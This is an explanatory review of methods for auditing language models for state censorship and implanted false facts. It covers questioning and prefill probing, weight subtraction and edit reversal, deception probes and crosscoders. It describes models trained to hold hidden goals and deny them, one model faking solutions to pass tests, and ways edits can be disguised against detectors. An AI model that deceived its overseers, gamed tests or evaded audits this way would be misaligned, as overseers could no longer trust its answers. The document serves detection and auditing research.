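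| Method | Answers by Qwen3-32B | Answers by Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The model judging an answer "by another model" | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The model asked to confess its errors | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Qwen3-32B judged its answers nearly as well as the uncensored model did, but the gap was larger for Qwen3-VL-8B. Asking for a confession worked much worse. Qwen3-VL-8B confessed to errors in 52% of its truthful answers and only 21% of its untruthful ones. All these scores exclude ambiguous answers, on which the measures of honesty conflicted, so an auditor who had to judge every answer would make more mistakes.

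The method also produces many false alarms when falsehoods are rare. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its untruthful answers and 8% of its truthful ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers were false, it would flag about 40 false answers and 79 true ones, so only a third of the flags would be correct. An auditor can use the flags to decide which answers to check against outside sources.

The probes require access to activations, but they take less computation to run than a written judgement. Casademunt and colleagues trained them on 306 pairs, each with the same true statement once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. Remarkably, probes trained this way had some success on political answers. They may detect something other than falsehood, though. On a standard test of common misconceptions, the probes ranked a false answer above a true one only 61% of the time in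 Qwen3-32B and 53% in Qwen3-VL-8B, where 50% is chance.

### Finding topics that are not on the list

All these methods start with a topic the auditor already suspects. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for refused topics without that starting point. It asks the model about "a sensitive topic" but supplies the opening words of the reply, so that the model continues a list of forbidden topics. The program takes up to ten topics from the list, removes duplicates and has the model write six requests about each new one. If the model refuses at least half of the requests, the program records the topic as forbidden and uses it to start another search. Testing the topics with requests matters because the supplied words can put the auditor's own ideas into the model's reply.

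The researchers first tried the program on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose developers had published the 36 topics it was trained to refuse. The program found 30 of them by the paper's detailed count (the abstract gives 31), while directly asking the model for its forbidden topics revealed 28. The program's advantage was much larger on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion weights. Direct questions revealed none of that model's restrictions on political topics about China, while the program found restrictions on subjects including Taiwan, protests and human rights.

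It also revealed a failure that a fixed test had missed. The American company Perplexity had retrained this DeepSeek model to remove the censorship and checked the result. Rager and colleagues found that the full version was free of the political refusals. But a compressed version, which stores each weight with fewer digits, refused ten groups of sensitive topics. Perplexity had been serving the compressed version to its customers and fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. An auditor should therefore test the exact version that people use.

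The program detects only refusals, so a model that answered every question with a falsehood would pass. An auditor could in principle keep the search and replace the refusal test with a comparison against another model's answers, though Rager and colleagues did not try this. The program also has to supply the start of the model's reply, which many commercial services don't allow, including those of OpenAI and Google at the time of the study. It may be easier to find leads by giving a model a document to continue. When Casademunt and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5, the models often wrote further examples of questions that a Chinese system would censor.

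### When the model no longer knows better

Auditors can detect a false answer by checking it against an outside reference, whatever caused the error. Methods that elicit a more accurate answer or ask the model to judge itself work only if the model still encodes the correct fact.

A false claim implanted with high belief depth, as Slocum and colleagues did, would defeat most of these questioning methods. The model would keep repeating the false version when sampled, its answers would agree across languages, and it would probably approve its own answer. None of the questioning studies described here tested a model with a false fact implanted this way, so how often the methods would fail is unknown. Computer-optimised prompts may recover more than handwritten ones, but both can recover the true version only if the model still retains it.

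Questioning a model can't reveal a fact it never learned, such as a little-reported arrest. An auditor with a court record or a witness's account can still show that the model's answer is false, but not that anyone trained the model to hide the truth.

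## Finding and reversing edits in the weights

Questioning a model can reveal an altered fact only if the auditor thinks to ask about it. An auditor who has the weights can look for the alteration directly, which is easiest with a copy of the model from before the change.

### Subtracting the original

The small ROME edit worked through earlier turned the matrix W = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] into W' = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]. Subtracting gives

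D = W' - W = [[-1, 0], [1, 0]]

Any matrix is a sum of pieces, each a column multiplied by a row. The size of each piece is its singular value, and the singular values of D are the square roots of the eigenvalues of DᵀD. Here DᵀD = [[2, 0], [0, 0]], so the singular values are √2 (about 1.41) and 0. Only one is non-zero, so a single column multiplied by a single row gives the whole difference. The row is (1, 0), the key that stood for the Space Needle.

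In a real model the row is a multiple of C⁻¹ k* instead of the key k* itself, because ROME takes account of the keys already in use. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, recover the key by multiplying the difference by C:

(W' - W) C = (v* - W k*) (k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k*)

Every row of the result is a multiple of k*. With MEMIT, the number of non-zero singular values normally equals the number of edits, so an auditor can count the edits. To identify the edited subjects, the auditor runs a list of candidates through the original model and measures how much of each candidate's key lies in the space that the rows span. In the small example, the Space Needle scores 1 and the landmark with the key (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8.

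When Sun and colleagues made 100 edits at once in each of three models, they found 94% to 99% of the edited subjects this way. Comparing only the output probabilities of the original and edited models found as few as 43%. They then looked for the question on which the edited model had become most certain. For MEMIT edits to simple sentences, the right question ranked first about half the time and was nearly always in the top 20, but the method did much worse on facts phrased as questions.

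The method works only if the auditor's list of candidates includes the right subject. This is easier for contested facts than for most others, because the auditor can start from events that the government is known to censor. Sun and colleagues also show that an editor who expects this check can disguise which subjects the edit concerns, though subtraction would still reveal that the file had changed. Later training makes the edit harder to find, because it changes almost every matrix and the edit becomes a small part of the difference. A rank-one difference also doesn't prove that someone used ROME, because the rank-one adapters that Slocum and colleagues trained would leave a similar mark, but in more matrices.

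Subtraction works best on altered copies of public models, because anyone can download the original. If a developer edits a model before its first release, outsiders have no original to subtract. A government that can give orders to a developer would probably want the edit made before then, so this harder case matters more here.

### Recognising an edited fact

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues made the first attempt at this harder case in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024). An edit tends to make a model assign an unusually high probability to its new answer. The researchers trained a classifier on the activations at the last token of a question and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. It needed only 126 training facts, half of them edited.

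The table shows its results for GPT-J on false facts from CounterFact, a standard test set. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of edits found, and guessing would score about 50. For the last column, the researchers trained the classifier on a different set of facts and tested it on an instruction-tuned version of the model. MALMEN, like MEND, uses a helper network to compute the weight changes.

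| Editing method | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.7 | 89.6 |
| MEMIT | 77.9 | 76.8 |
| MEND | 59.4 | Not tested |
| MALMEN | 62.0 | 25.9 |

The classifier recognises ROME edits well but does poorly on edits that change the model's confidence less. On GPT-2 XL, its score for MALMEN edits fell to 6.8 on unfamiliar data.

Even for ROME, the classifier wrongly flagged about 9% of the unedited facts, so false alarms would again outnumber correct detections if edits were rare. The auditor also has to supply the facts to check and know which editing method to train the classifier to detect.

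### Reading the inserted answer

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to work without a list of facts. Their tracing method, EditScope, treats the edited matrix as the input. They put edited matrices into the model one at a time, always with the same five meaningless tokens, and trained some of the surrounding weights until the model responded with the answer that each edit had inserted.

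After training on 600 edited matrices, EditScope identified the inserted answer for new ROME edits 99% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 91% in Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy fell as low as 88.5% on a variant of ROME, and stayed above 85% on kinds of facts absent from the training set. It also worked on MEND, and on MEMIT in one of two models, but it identified the inserted answer in less than 3% of AlphaEdit edits. The researchers think this is because AlphaEdit makes the new answer less dominant.

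An inserted answer gives auditors a useful lead, but it doesn't show which fact was changed. "40" could be a death toll, an age or a number of provinces. A separate classifier predicted the relation, meaning the type of fact edited, such as a person's birthplace, from the edited matrix. Choosing among 30 relations, it was right 65% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 27% in Llama 3.

The training set poses a larger problem. The method is meant for an auditor who lacks the original matrix, but the researchers made their 600 examples by editing the original model. An auditor who had that model could find the edit by subtracting the original matrix from the edited one.

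### Removing the largest pieces

Youssef and colleagues also reverse edits, using a method that needs no training. If an edit makes one answer dominate, it should be among the largest components of the edited matrix, so they remove the components with the highest singular values and keep the rest. The table gives the best result for ROME edits in each model, judged by the next token.

| Model | Pieces removed | Original answer returned | Inserted answer remained |
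|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The headline figure of 94% comes from the oldest and smallest model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the inserted answer remained after the reversal about a quarter of the time. Llama 3 did no worse on six general tests after the reversal, so the procedure seems to do little damage.

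Choosing how many pieces to remove is harder than the table suggests, because the researchers had the original answers and could see which number worked best. Removing 15 would have worked almost as well in all four models, but AlphaEdit edits required removing 475 from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, more than half of the total. An auditor who doesn't know the editing method has no obvious way to choose between 15 and 2,000.

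Reversing an edit does not always restore the model's original answer or produce a true one. GPT-2 XL originally completed a sentence about the country of National Highway 45 with "Georgia". The edit changed the answer to "Venezuela", and the reversal changed it to "Mexico". Even a perfect reversal would only restore the original answer, which for a contested fact might already be the official account.

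Mao and colleagues are more pessimistic about reversal. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), their paper presenting EditRisk-Bench, reports that a classifier can detect ROME and MEMIT edits but that the edits are difficult to undo without the original model. That analysis was preliminary. The results for GPT-2 XL contradict it, though the weaker results for Qwen2.5 fit it better. Removing whole pieces also undoes legitimate corrections along with false edits. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) addresses this with a method that learns which entries within the largest pieces to shrink.

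The same operation can help show whether a matrix contains any edit. Youssef and colleagues removed between zero and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave for each of 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages. GPT-J averaged 2.46 different continuations with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones, while Llama 3 averaged 1.84 and 1.36. The auditor doesn't need a list of facts for this check, but does need to know what is normal for that matrix. Edits to the older models also produced a more striking sign, a huge increase in the similarity between the rows of the matrix, but this did not appear in Llama 3.

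### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. They trained a single mask, a list of entries in the edited matrix to set to zero, for all the facts. They trained it to make the original answer more probable than the inserted one, while removing few weights and keeping the model's outputs close to those of the unedited model. This required access to the unedited model and a large set of known edits, 3,000 for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT.

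For ROME, the mask removed 10% to 15% of the edited matrix and reversed 68% to 82% of unseen edits across three models. For MEMIT, it removed 4.5% to 9% of one edited matrix and reversed 70% to 78%. An edit counted as reversed if the original answer became more probable than the inserted one, even if a third answer was the most probable. The masked model's most probable answer matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases. For kinds of facts absent from its training set, the ROME mask reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL but only 59% in Llama 3.2.

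A mask contains no facts about Paris or Marie Curie, so the old answers must come from the weights that remain. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress a fact instead of overwriting it. They traced each layer's contribution to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution was about 35 times as large as usual, which caused attention heads in later layers to give it far too much weight. The later feed-forward blocks behaved much as before. Applying the mask removed the excess attention and left these blocks almost unchanged.

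This would also explain why edits spread so poorly to related facts, since the rest of the model's knowledge stays the same. To test the explanation, the researchers kept the mask in place while making new ROME edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Capturing attention therefore seems important to most edits, though more than a third succeeded without the masked weights. The evidence is stronger for GPT-2 XL than for Llama 3.2. In GPT-2 XL, the expected answer had an average probability of 4.5% before editing, and the inserted answer had an average probability of 87% afterwards. In Llama 3.2, both probabilities were below 0.1%.

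### Recovering the old answer through the prompt

If the old fact is still in the weights, a suitable input might bring it out without changing them. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) introduced MEMENTO, which places a learned prefix before the question. The prefix consists of 16 lists of numbers in the form the model uses for tokens, but they need not correspond to actual words. Training on 1,000 known edits adjusts these numbers to make the edited model more likely to give the original answers. It also uses the original model's outputs as a target and penalizes any change the prefix makes to the model's response to unrelated text.

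On 1,000 other edited facts, the prefix restored the original model's first choice 80% of the time, averaged over three models and five editing methods. One Mask did so about 73% of the time in the same tests. MEMENTO also worked on AlphaEdit, and a prefix trained on one method's edits recovered 74% to 83% of facts edited with the others. MEMENTO therefore depends less on knowing the editing method, although all five methods compute their keys and values as MEMIT does.

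Baser and colleagues also searched for a prefix made of ordinary text, which recovered 49% of the facts. An auditor could type such a prefix into a chat service, and the researchers present it as a tool for auditing models from the outside. However, finding the prefix required the edited model's weights and the original answers to the training facts. The method would help most when an auditor can download a model and wants to test a public service that runs a similar one.

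A changed answer does not prove that a model was edited. When the researchers used the numerical prefixes on unedited models, the share of correct answers rose from 36% to 55%, so the prefixes apparently help models recall facts in general. If a prefix changed a death toll from 40 to 800, that would show that the model can produce the higher number, but not that someone had inserted the lower one. Comparing the prefixes' effect on disputed and undisputed events would give a better indication of an edit.

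*The Tokens Remember* (2026) changes the input in a simpler way. Its method, Toketive, keeps the words of the question but splits them into tokens in unusual ways. An edit responds to the key for the usual tokens, so a different split may not trigger it. Toketive looks for splits that reveal an altered fact and reconstruct the earlier answer. It needs neither training nor the original model, but the auditor must be able to control the tokens directly, which an ordinary chat website doesn't allow.

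### What the methods need

The table sets out what an auditor would have to supply for each method as the researchers tested it.

| Method | Known edits for training | Use of the original model | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | None | Essential | Candidate subjects |
| 2024 classifier | 63, plus 63 unedited facts | To make practice edits | Facts to check |
| EditScope | 600 | To make practice edits | The edited matrix |
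| Removing the largest pieces | None | Only to choose how many | The edited layers |
| One Mask | 1,000 to 3,000 | As a target in training | The edited layer |
| MEMENTO, numerical prefix | 1,000 | As a target in training | A question about the fact |
| MEMENTO, text prefix | 1,000 | To make practice edits | A question about the fact |
| Toketive | None | None | A question about the fact and control of the tokens |

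An auditor without the original could treat the suspect file as clean, make practice edits to it and use them to train EditScope, a mask or a prefix. If all edits work through the same weights, this might also expose or reverse the hidden edit. The idea is reasonable, but the published tests start from clean models.

The test conditions also differ from any likely real case. The largest models in these experiments have about eight billion weights, and GPT-2 XL dates from 2019. The best current models are far larger and reason at length before they answer. The facts are mostly short completions, such as the city where someone worked or the instrument a musician plays. An official account of a massacre would need many connected edits, and MEMIT edits became harder to reverse as their number grew. With 1,000 edits at once, removing the largest pieces restored only 47% of the original answers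 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Researchers also have no confirmed real edit of a contested fact to test the methods on. They can measure how often a detector finds edits they made themselves, but they have little evidence about how often it would raise a false alarm on the many fine-tuned and merged models that people publish.

### After more training, or training on documents

People often fine-tune a model after downloading it, which can weaken an edit even if nobody knows it is there. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned edited models on unrelated tasks, covering 254 configurations. On one set of facts, the edits' success rate fell by an average of 16% of its starting value in GPT-J and 40% in Llama 2. Some of the paper's tables are inconsistent with one another, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

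Someone who suspects an edit can try to remove it by training selected layers of the model. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, about 91% still worked after training on all layers, but only 58% did after training on the edited layers alone. Training only the edited layers also led to a lower score on the new tasks, 65% instead of 81%. Training only the unedited layers left 60% of the edits working and reduced that score less.

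When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model does not always return to its original answer. One model placed the French engraver Laurent Cars in Paris before an edit, in Philadelphia after it, and in London after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could thus turn a falsified fact into an answer that matches neither the evidence nor the official account, and an auditor would reasonably take it for an ordinary mistake. From a few examples, Cheng and colleagues found that edits that changed an answer to a common word, such as "English", seemed to last longer than edits that changed it to a rare one.

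It is unclear how well the detectors would work on a model that someone had edited and then fine-tuned. The 2024 classifier did well on ROME edits in instruction-tuned models, but the researchers made those edits after the tuning.

False claims from synthetic documents are likely to be harder still. Document training makes small changes across many layers and does not tie the claim to one subject's key, so there may be no dominant piece to remove. Deeply implanted claims also affect answers to related questions, whereas the mask and prefix bring back isolated facts. Researchers developed the methods in the table for targeted edits, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves fine-tuning to future work. Subtraction would still show that the model had been trained and which layers had changed, but not what it had learned.

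General tests of ability would not reveal the change either. When Mao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to insert misinformation, its general-knowledge score rose by five points.

In November 2026, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* gave AI models the weights of small language models to read as plain text. In all ten runs, OpenAI's Astra flagged a model that the researchers had poisoned during its original training. When they instead poisoned a clean model with a little extra training, Astra flagged it in seven runs. Even then, it could not tell what the poisoning did, and mostly concluded that the model had learned to stop writing early. In a harder test, Qwen3.8-27B received a base model and two adapters, one of them malicious, and picked the malicious one in 14 of 32 attempts, no better than guessing.

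## Reading a model's activations and comparing it with other models

Comparing weights can show that someone has retrained a model, but not what the model learned. Its activations are often more informative because they change with the text it is processing. An auditor can train a probe on them to flag answers that the model represents as false, or compare them with another model's activations.

### What a probe measures

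To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on examples with known labels and records the activations h, often at the last token. The simplest probe then computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^-(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a single number. Training adjusts w and b until p is near 1 for the false examples and near 0 for the true ones. If w = (1, -0.5), b = -0.5 and h = (2, 1), then w·h + b = 2 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 1, and p is about 0.73. The researcher chooses a threshold and flags any answer that scores above it.

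The meaning of p depends on the probe's training examples. A truth probe learns from true and false statements, so it estimates whether the model treats a statement as true. A deception probe learns from honest and dishonest answers, so it estimates whether an answer conflicts with what the model treats as true. Neither probe checks whether a statement is actually true. If a model has been trained to treat a death toll of 800 as 40, both probes can fail to flag the false number, much as the truth probe used by Slocum and colleagues accepted most of the plausible implanted claims. A perfect score on the training examples doesn't show that a probe works either, since Frank got the same score with shuffled labels.

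Deception probes are therefore better suited to models that still know the facts and have learned not to state them.

### Training on 163,000 transcripts

The largest test of such probes is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026). It looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. It accepts three kinds of evidence for what a model believes: something stated earlier in the conversation, the answer the model gives when nothing pushes it to lie, or training that must have taught it the fact. True but misleading statements do not count, so omissions and much official framing fall outside what the probes are meant to catch.

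Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. Most are existing conversations with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of yes or no. The transcript shows whether the reply is false, so the same data can be used for any model. A check by Claude Fable 5 suggested that only 0.74% of the labels are wrong. However, the conversations are mostly artificial, and only 5.5% include written reasoning.

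The team trained four kinds of probe. The simplest applies the formula above to one token at several layers and averages the results. The most complex, the axial probe, is a small neural network that uses activations from six layers across the entire last question and answer. To test an answer, the researchers usually add the question "Did you respond truthfully?", score the transcript once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No", and subtract one score from the other. This should cancel whatever the conversation's topic adds to both scores.

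The probes transferred well to unfamiliar situations. In one test, AI agents did office tasks while secretly pursuing a second task, such as diverting money. The best probe ranked a harmful step above a harmless one 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read the agents' actions as text. The probes took far less compute to run and were still improving when the training data ran out.

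### The test on political censorship

For political falsehoods, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked five Qwen3.5 models (2 billion to 397 billion weights) and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) the 90 questions that Casademunt and colleagues had selected. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each answer from 0 (truthful) to 100 (deceptive). The researchers kept answers scoring above 90 as false and those below 10 as honest, and sampled until they had at least 100 of each from every model.

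On every model except the smallest, all four probes ranked a false answer above an honest one at least 98% of the time. On Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest, they did so only 61% to 80% of the time. The researchers had not trained the probes on these answers, so the probes could not simply have learned what this judge labels propaganda.

Ranking answers is easier than deciding which ones to flag. The team then used honest transcripts from FIBS to set a threshold in advance, and scored only the version with the reply "Yes".

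| Model | False answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, three of the four probes | Not informative | Most |
| Qwen3.5, 9 to 397 billion weights, axial probe | 86% to 100% | 4% at most |
| Kimi K3, axial probe | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K3, simplest probe | 17% | Not stated |

The simplest probe ranked Kimi K3's answers almost perfectly, but at this threshold it missed most of the false ones. An auditor would have to check the threshold for each new model.

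The test was also easier than a real audit because the researchers left out between 81% and 92% of the answers, all from the middle of the scale. The omitted answers probably included many plain falsehoods, since the judge's instructions allow a score between 71 and 90 for an answer that there is "no credible evidence" of a well-documented abuse. The judge rated 69% of Kimi K3's answers as deceptive, but only about 10% scored above 90. It is unknown how well the probes work on the omitted answers.

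Another problem is that each model's honest answers came from just 2 to 22 of the 90 questions. A probe could do well partly by recognising the subjects of those questions, although subtracting the two scores should reduce this effect. The paper prints one pair of answers to the same question, about Hong Kong's 2019 local elections. The axial probe correctly scored the deceptive answer higher (-4.84) than the truthful one (-15.93). A set of such pairs would be much better evidence.

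The researchers used pairs in a test without politics. They chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a note with a letter supposedly from the answer key. The letter matched the model's own choice only some of the time, so the researchers knew when the model was arguing for an answer it had not chosen without the note. On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion weights and on three of the four other models, the axial probe flagged 53% to 97% of the false answers and at most 7% of the honest ones. This is the stronger evidence that the probes respond to a conflict with the model's own belief.

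An auditor may not always need a probe. The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "No" and "Yes". This method ranked Kimi K3's political answers by truthfulness perfectly, and ranked the Qwen3.5 models' political answers correctly 70% to 96% of the time. It requires next-token probabilities, which some services provide, but no access to activations.

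### Hidden goals

The probes did worse on eight altered versions of Qwen3.6-27B. Each version was trained to pursue a hidden goal, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. With the threshold set to flag no more than 2% of honest denials, the axial probe detected between 5% and 94% of false denials, with a median of 40%.

The probe did best on a model trained to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers only. The model denied having this goal both to business customers and to users of the free service, and a reader who saw only the denials could not have told the false ones from the true ones. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users, which were true because the model had no such goal for them.

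The probe did worst on a model trained to give wrong answers to mathematics questions in English. When the conversation already contained an example of the model doing this, the probe ranked its false denials correctly 93% of the time, compared with 63% without the example. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that without the example, the model may not believe it has the goal of answering wrongly. An auditor could try the same with a censored event by getting the model to discuss it before asking the question it usually answers falsely.

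### When falsehoods are rare

Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 statements from a model, 50 of them falsified, and uses a probe that catches 60% of the falsified statements and wrongly flags 1% of the true ones.

- The probe catches 0.6 × 50 = 30 falsified statements and misses 20.
- It also flags 0.01 × 9,950 = 99.5, or about 100, true statements.
- Of about 130 alarms, 30 are correct, which is 23%.

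In general, if a share q of the statements is false, the probe catches a share r of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are correct is

q r / (q r + (1 - q) f)

In this example, f would have to fall to about 0.3% for half the alarms to be correct. With the rates of 40% and 2% measured in the hidden-goal test, the auditor would get 20 correct alarms and 199 false ones. At the upper limit of 4% in the political test, even a probe that caught every falsehood would give about eight false alarms for each correct one.

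The available tests are also too small to establish a false alarm rate below 1%. If a probe flags none of 100 independent honest answers, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. Several answers to the same question are not independent, so the uncertainty in the political test is greater.

A probe can still save a lot of work, because an auditor has to check only 130 statements against outside sources instead of 10,000, and falsehoods are 46 times as common among those 130 as in the full set. Starting with suspicious topics would reduce false alarms. If the same 50 falsehoods were among only 200 statements about censored events, the probe would again catch 30 but raise only one or two false alarms. This assumes that the probe is no more likely to flag a true statement about a sensitive event than a true statement about anything else, which an auditor would have to test.

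### One dictionary for two models

Probes test one answer at a time and need labelled examples. Comparing two models can suggest topics that the auditor had not thought to test. But an auditor cannot simply subtract the activations of models from different companies, because the same position in the two lists of activations means different things and the lists may differ in length.

Jiralerspong and Bricken get around this with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for both models. A feature is a pattern that recurs in the activations, such as one for leap years. The crosscoder gives each feature a strength f on a piece of text, and a direction in each model that uses it. It then rebuilds both models' activations on that text:

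h_A ≈ sum of f × a over the shared features and those reserved for model A

h_B ≈ sum of f × b over the shared features and those reserved for model B

Here a and b are a feature's directions in the two models. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the errors in both sums small, with only about 200 features active at a time. Earlier crosscoders didn't reserve any features for either model, and their training was biased towards shared features because one shared feature can reduce both errors. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model removes that bias.

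The dictionary for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model. Training used 100 million matched pairs of activations from web pages and chat conversations. One feature reserved for Qwen responded to text about Chinese dissidents and human rights. Only steering showed that this feature controlled whether Qwen followed the Communist Party's account, because the same description could fit a feature in a model that is unusually frank about the subject.

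The researchers steered this feature at a range of strengths on 30 questions about subjects such as Tibet and press freedom, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers. A positive shift made Qwen's answers more favourable to the Communist Party and a negative shift made them less so, and the text stayed coherent. A version of the feature translated for Llama had almost no effect on Llama's answers. Llama's feature for American exceptionalism changed Llama's answers but not Qwen's. When the researchers steered on questions about other countries, the models still brought up the party or American greatness, so the features do not represent propaganda or national pride in general.

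Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. When the researchers turned these up and asked "What's on your mind?", Qwen answered with the party's position on each subject. The narrower features did not appear every time the researchers trained a dictionary.

| Feature | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5%, run 1 | 5%, run 2 | 5%, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment (Qwen) | Found | Found | Found | Found | Found |
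| American exceptionalism (Llama) | Found | Found | Found | No | Found |
| Chinese lending (Qwen) | No | Found | Found | No | Found |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | No | No | Found | Found | No |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | No | No | Found | No | Found |

The three runs with 5% reserved differed only in their random starting point. An auditor who trained one dictionary and found no Taiwan feature could conclude little about the model. A single falsified date would probably be even harder to find, because it would affect very little of the text used to train the dictionary. The dictionary also leaves about 18% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

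Most of the reserved features are also of no interest. Each model had 6,553, including ones for hiking trails and the phrase "building material". Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as potentially interesting, but the great majority of those concerned violence, hacking, sex and other general safety subjects. Many had close counterparts among the other model's reserved features, so they were probably not unique to either model. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for a first screening. They already expected to find political features because of earlier work by Rager and colleagues, but a second comparison surprised them with a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that makes the model refuse requests for copyrighted text.

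They do not say where any of the features came from. A national slant does not prove that a government ordered it. Nobody has suggested, for example, that the US government ordered Meta to create the American feature.

### Traces of narrow training

An auditor who has an earlier version of the same model can subtract activations directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 altered models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They ran the original and altered versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

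d = average of (h_altered - h_original)

Although the texts had nothing to do with the training, d revealed what the training was about. The researchers translated d into words, and also added it to the altered model's activations to see what the model would write. For a small model trained on false claims about baking, the words included "culinary". With d added, the model was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist and began to write about a method for baking cakes.

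The researchers gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and let it ask both versions of the model five questions. The agent identified the general subject or purpose of the training in 91% of the models. The best agent without the activation differences did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the differences gave a largely complete description for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them. An auditor would thus often learn that someone had trained a model on baking, but not that the false claim was a temperature of 450°F.

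The trace seems to arise because every training document is about the same subject, so the model learns a bias toward that subject in all contexts. The trace faded quickly when the researchers added ordinary web pages to the training data. With as many web pages as synthetic documents, the agent could no longer reliably name even the subject. Slocum and colleagues used the same proportion in their main experiments to stop the model from bringing up the false claim unprompted. A developer could therefore remove most of the trace unintentionally, just by trying to make a better model. However, the added pages also weakened the false belief, considerably in one of the three small models tested and less in the other two.

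Broad training, such as teaching a model to chat, left little or no readable trace. The method is therefore best suited to altered copies trained on a narrow subject. It would probably miss a few false facts that a developer included in a large and varied round of post-training.

### Auditing tools in practice

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured in *AuditBench* whether such tools help an investigator who does not know what to look for. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to admit the behaviour. The behaviour that most resembles a state's influence on a model is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

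Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the investigator. In addition to ordinary chat, it received one of the tools in the table. It had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| Additional tool | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
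| A helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the start of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not read activations. Tools that read them raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. With stronger training against confessing, they made results slightly worse. Steering towards honesty made results worse because the models confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

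A tool can also produce good evidence that the investigator fails to use. Sheshadri and colleagues found that when the agent had to write its own texts for the model to continue, it wrote none in two-thirds of its attempts. In another case, features inside a model pointed to programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed that the model was faking solutions to pass tests. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might do better.

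Minder and colleagues' agent could compare the model with the original, which none of the tools in *AuditBench* did, and this may explain why the results seem to conflict. Models trained on documents were easier to investigate than models trained on example conversations. When models trained on conversations also had the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised success by more than about two percentage points. The 14 behaviours are habits and loyalties rather than false facts, so the percentages may not apply to a falsified death toll.

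### Access, reference models and evasion

Few outside auditors have the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3 and read its activations, even if they have the weights. Testing a smaller model from the same family is a poor substitute. The probes that worked on the large Qwen3.5 models failed on the smallest, and the larger models gave fewer flatly false answers.

A comparison also depends on having a reference model without the false account. Minder and colleagues found that the agent did about as well when they compared the altered model with the version from before post-training, which developers publish more often than intermediate versions. That earlier version would not help if the pretraining text already included the false account, because both versions would contain it. Using a model from another country only partly avoids this problem, since American models have also learned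 from Chinese state media. Models trained on one another's output can also share a slant.

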